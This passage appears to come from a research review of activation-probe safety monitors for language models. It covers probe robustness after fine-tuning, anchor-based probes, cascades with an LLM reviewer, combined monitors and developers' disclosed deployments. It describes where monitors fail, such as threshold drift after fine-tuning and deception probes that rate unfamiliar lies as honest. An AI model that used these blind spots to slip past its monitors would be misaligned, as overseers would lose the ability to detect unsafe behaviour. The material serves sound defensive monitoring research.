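The linear probes in both of these studies could weight every dimension. A probe restricted to a few directions might last longer, because changes to the model would affect its scores only along those directions. If an update moves every activation by a vector Δ, a linear probe's scores all move by w · Δ, and any part of Δ outside a restricted probe's directions does not affect its scores.

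But even a small shift along the probe's direction can make its threshold unreliable. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, the average activation of harmless prompts moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with a cosine of at most 0.06. The shift was so large that even its small component along the probe's direction noticeably changed how many prompts the probe flagged. A restricted probe would avoid this problem only if updates barely moved activations along the directions it keeps.

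The evidence on the difference of means is mixed. Llorente-Saguer computed this direction in each base model and applied it to the chat version of the same model. In three of four model families, AUROC stayed within about 0.01 of the AUROC for the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-3, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. Resetting the threshold would not help, because the 17.5% was already calculated with a threshold set on the chat model's scores.

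*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares ordinary probes with probes that read each activation as a set of angles to the activations of fixed "anchor" examples. In the main experiments, these probes read 300 or 600 numbers instead of the 2,048 to 4,096 in a full activation. One version measures the angles at a single layer, and another joins the activations of several layers before measuring them. The table shows the range of AUROC losses across four settings in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusals.

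| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, six layers joined | Anchors, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

The six-layer version held up much better than the ordinary probes. However, the single-layer version did worse than the ordinary probes on the larger model, so compactness alone does not explain the improvement. Combining layers may explain more of it. Each ordinary probe reads only one layer, so a fairer comparison would include an ordinary probe that reads all six together.

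The anchor method also differs from restricting a probe to a few directions, because each angle depends on the whole activation. In tests on safety data, it reduced performance on familiar data without improving robustness. On two collections of harmful and harmless conversations, the anchored probes' AUROC was 0.011 and 0.016 lower than the ordinary probes' on familiar data. When Bakker and Louizos trained the probes on one collection and tested them on the other, the two kinds had similar average AUROCs, 0.779 and 0.783.

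### Deferring uncertain cases

An operator can also have a second, more expensive monitor check the probe's uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues did this for cyberattack requests, using a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a request as safe if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. They report that a cascade can beat the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

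Their error measure weights a one-point rise in the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a one-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. Because unsafe cases are rare, each missed attack still counts for far more than each false alarm. If 100 of 10 million interactions are unsafe, one point of false positives is about 100,000 false alarms, and ten points of misses is 10 missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

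Losing accuracy on familiar data matters less in a cascade, because a false alarm from the probe triggers some extra computation instead of a refusal or a human review. The probe can then use a much looser threshold. In the hypothetical example, restricting the monitor lowered recall on familiar cases by 30 points at a 0.1% false positive rate but by only 15 points at 1%. If the loss keeps shrinking as the threshold loosens, a restricted probe suits the first stage of a cascade better than the final alarm.

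But the second stage can only catch cases that the first stage sends to it. When tested on unfamiliar lies, some deception probes ranked most of the lies as more honest than truthful answers. A cascade built on such a probe would pass many of those lies as safe without consulting the language model.

### Running a raw and a restricted probe together

The operator could instead run both probes on every interaction. A second probe adds almost no computation, so the main drawback is extra false alarms. If each probe flags 0.1% of safe interactions and the operator responds to an alarm from either one, there will be between 10,000 and 20,000 false alarms a day, depending on how often both probes flag the same conversations. With the hypothetical recalls and 40 unfamiliar cases, the pair catches at least 80% of the familiar cases and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, or at least 60 in total. The raw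 monitor alone caught 52, but a fair comparison would allow it 20,000 false alarms too. If that increased its recall to 84% on familiar cases and 13% on unfamiliar ones, it would catch about 56, still fewer than the pair.

Averaging the two scores is less promising. If both probes are linear and read the same activations, a weighted average of their scores is another linear probe, with weights αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, and training a raw probe on more varied data could produce the same weights. Responding to an alarm from either probe usually gives a rule that no single linear probe can reproduce.

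Tests of other pairs show that combining monitors can help when they make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a text classifier, which was a fine-tuned language model. The pair stopped more jailbreaks than either monitor alone and more than a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, which inflates the result somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

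Gao's results were less consistent. For high-stakes conversations, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, a text-based monitor caught 38% of cases, an activation monitor caught 50%, and the two combined caught 64%. For refusals, the combination caught no more than the activation monitor alone. For planted instructions, the combination caught one unsafe case out of 38, while each monitor alone caught two.

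A raw probe and a restricted one might make more similar mistakes than a probe and a text classifier, since both probes read the same model. But two probes may still differ usefully. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found one direction from the last token and another from the maximum over the prompt's tokens. The two were about 73 degrees apart, and removing the last-token direction hardly affected a probe that used the maximum. A test of combining a raw and a restricted probe should fix the total number of false alarms and compare the pair with one raw probe and with two raw probes trained on different data. The second comparison is needed to tell whether any gain comes from restricting one of the probes or simply from having two monitors.

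### What developers have disclosed

By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all published accounts of monitoring systems that use activation probes. The accounts focus more on how the probes fit into the wider system than on which features the probes should read.

Kramár and colleagues at Google wrote in January 2026 that their findings had informed the misuse probes running in Gemini. The designs they tested read a middle layer and can use every dimension of its activations, but the researchers did not specify which one Google deployed.

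Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear probe on the model's activations to score every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier, and their final score is a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic reported that in a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For a service with 10 million interactions a day, that would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

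Anthropic's test of which layers to use comes closest to testing the effect of restricting a monitor's input. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, a probe on all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers missed about 1.4% of jailbreaks, and probes on fewer layers missed more. The jailbreaks came from testers whose attempts were not in the training data. This is evidence that extra activations can help even at a strict threshold and against new attackers. It is weaker evidence against restricting a probe to well-chosen directions, because leaving out a whole layer discards useful and incidental features together.

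In OpenAI's account, probes run before a language-model reviewer, a setup that could work with either raw or restricted probes. Rakuten's system uses sparse features, but it looks for personal information, which, unlike much deception, is visible in the text. To help other developers choose, a company would need to run a raw and a restricted probe on the same live traffic at the same false positive rate, and publish how many unsafe cases of known and new kinds each caught.
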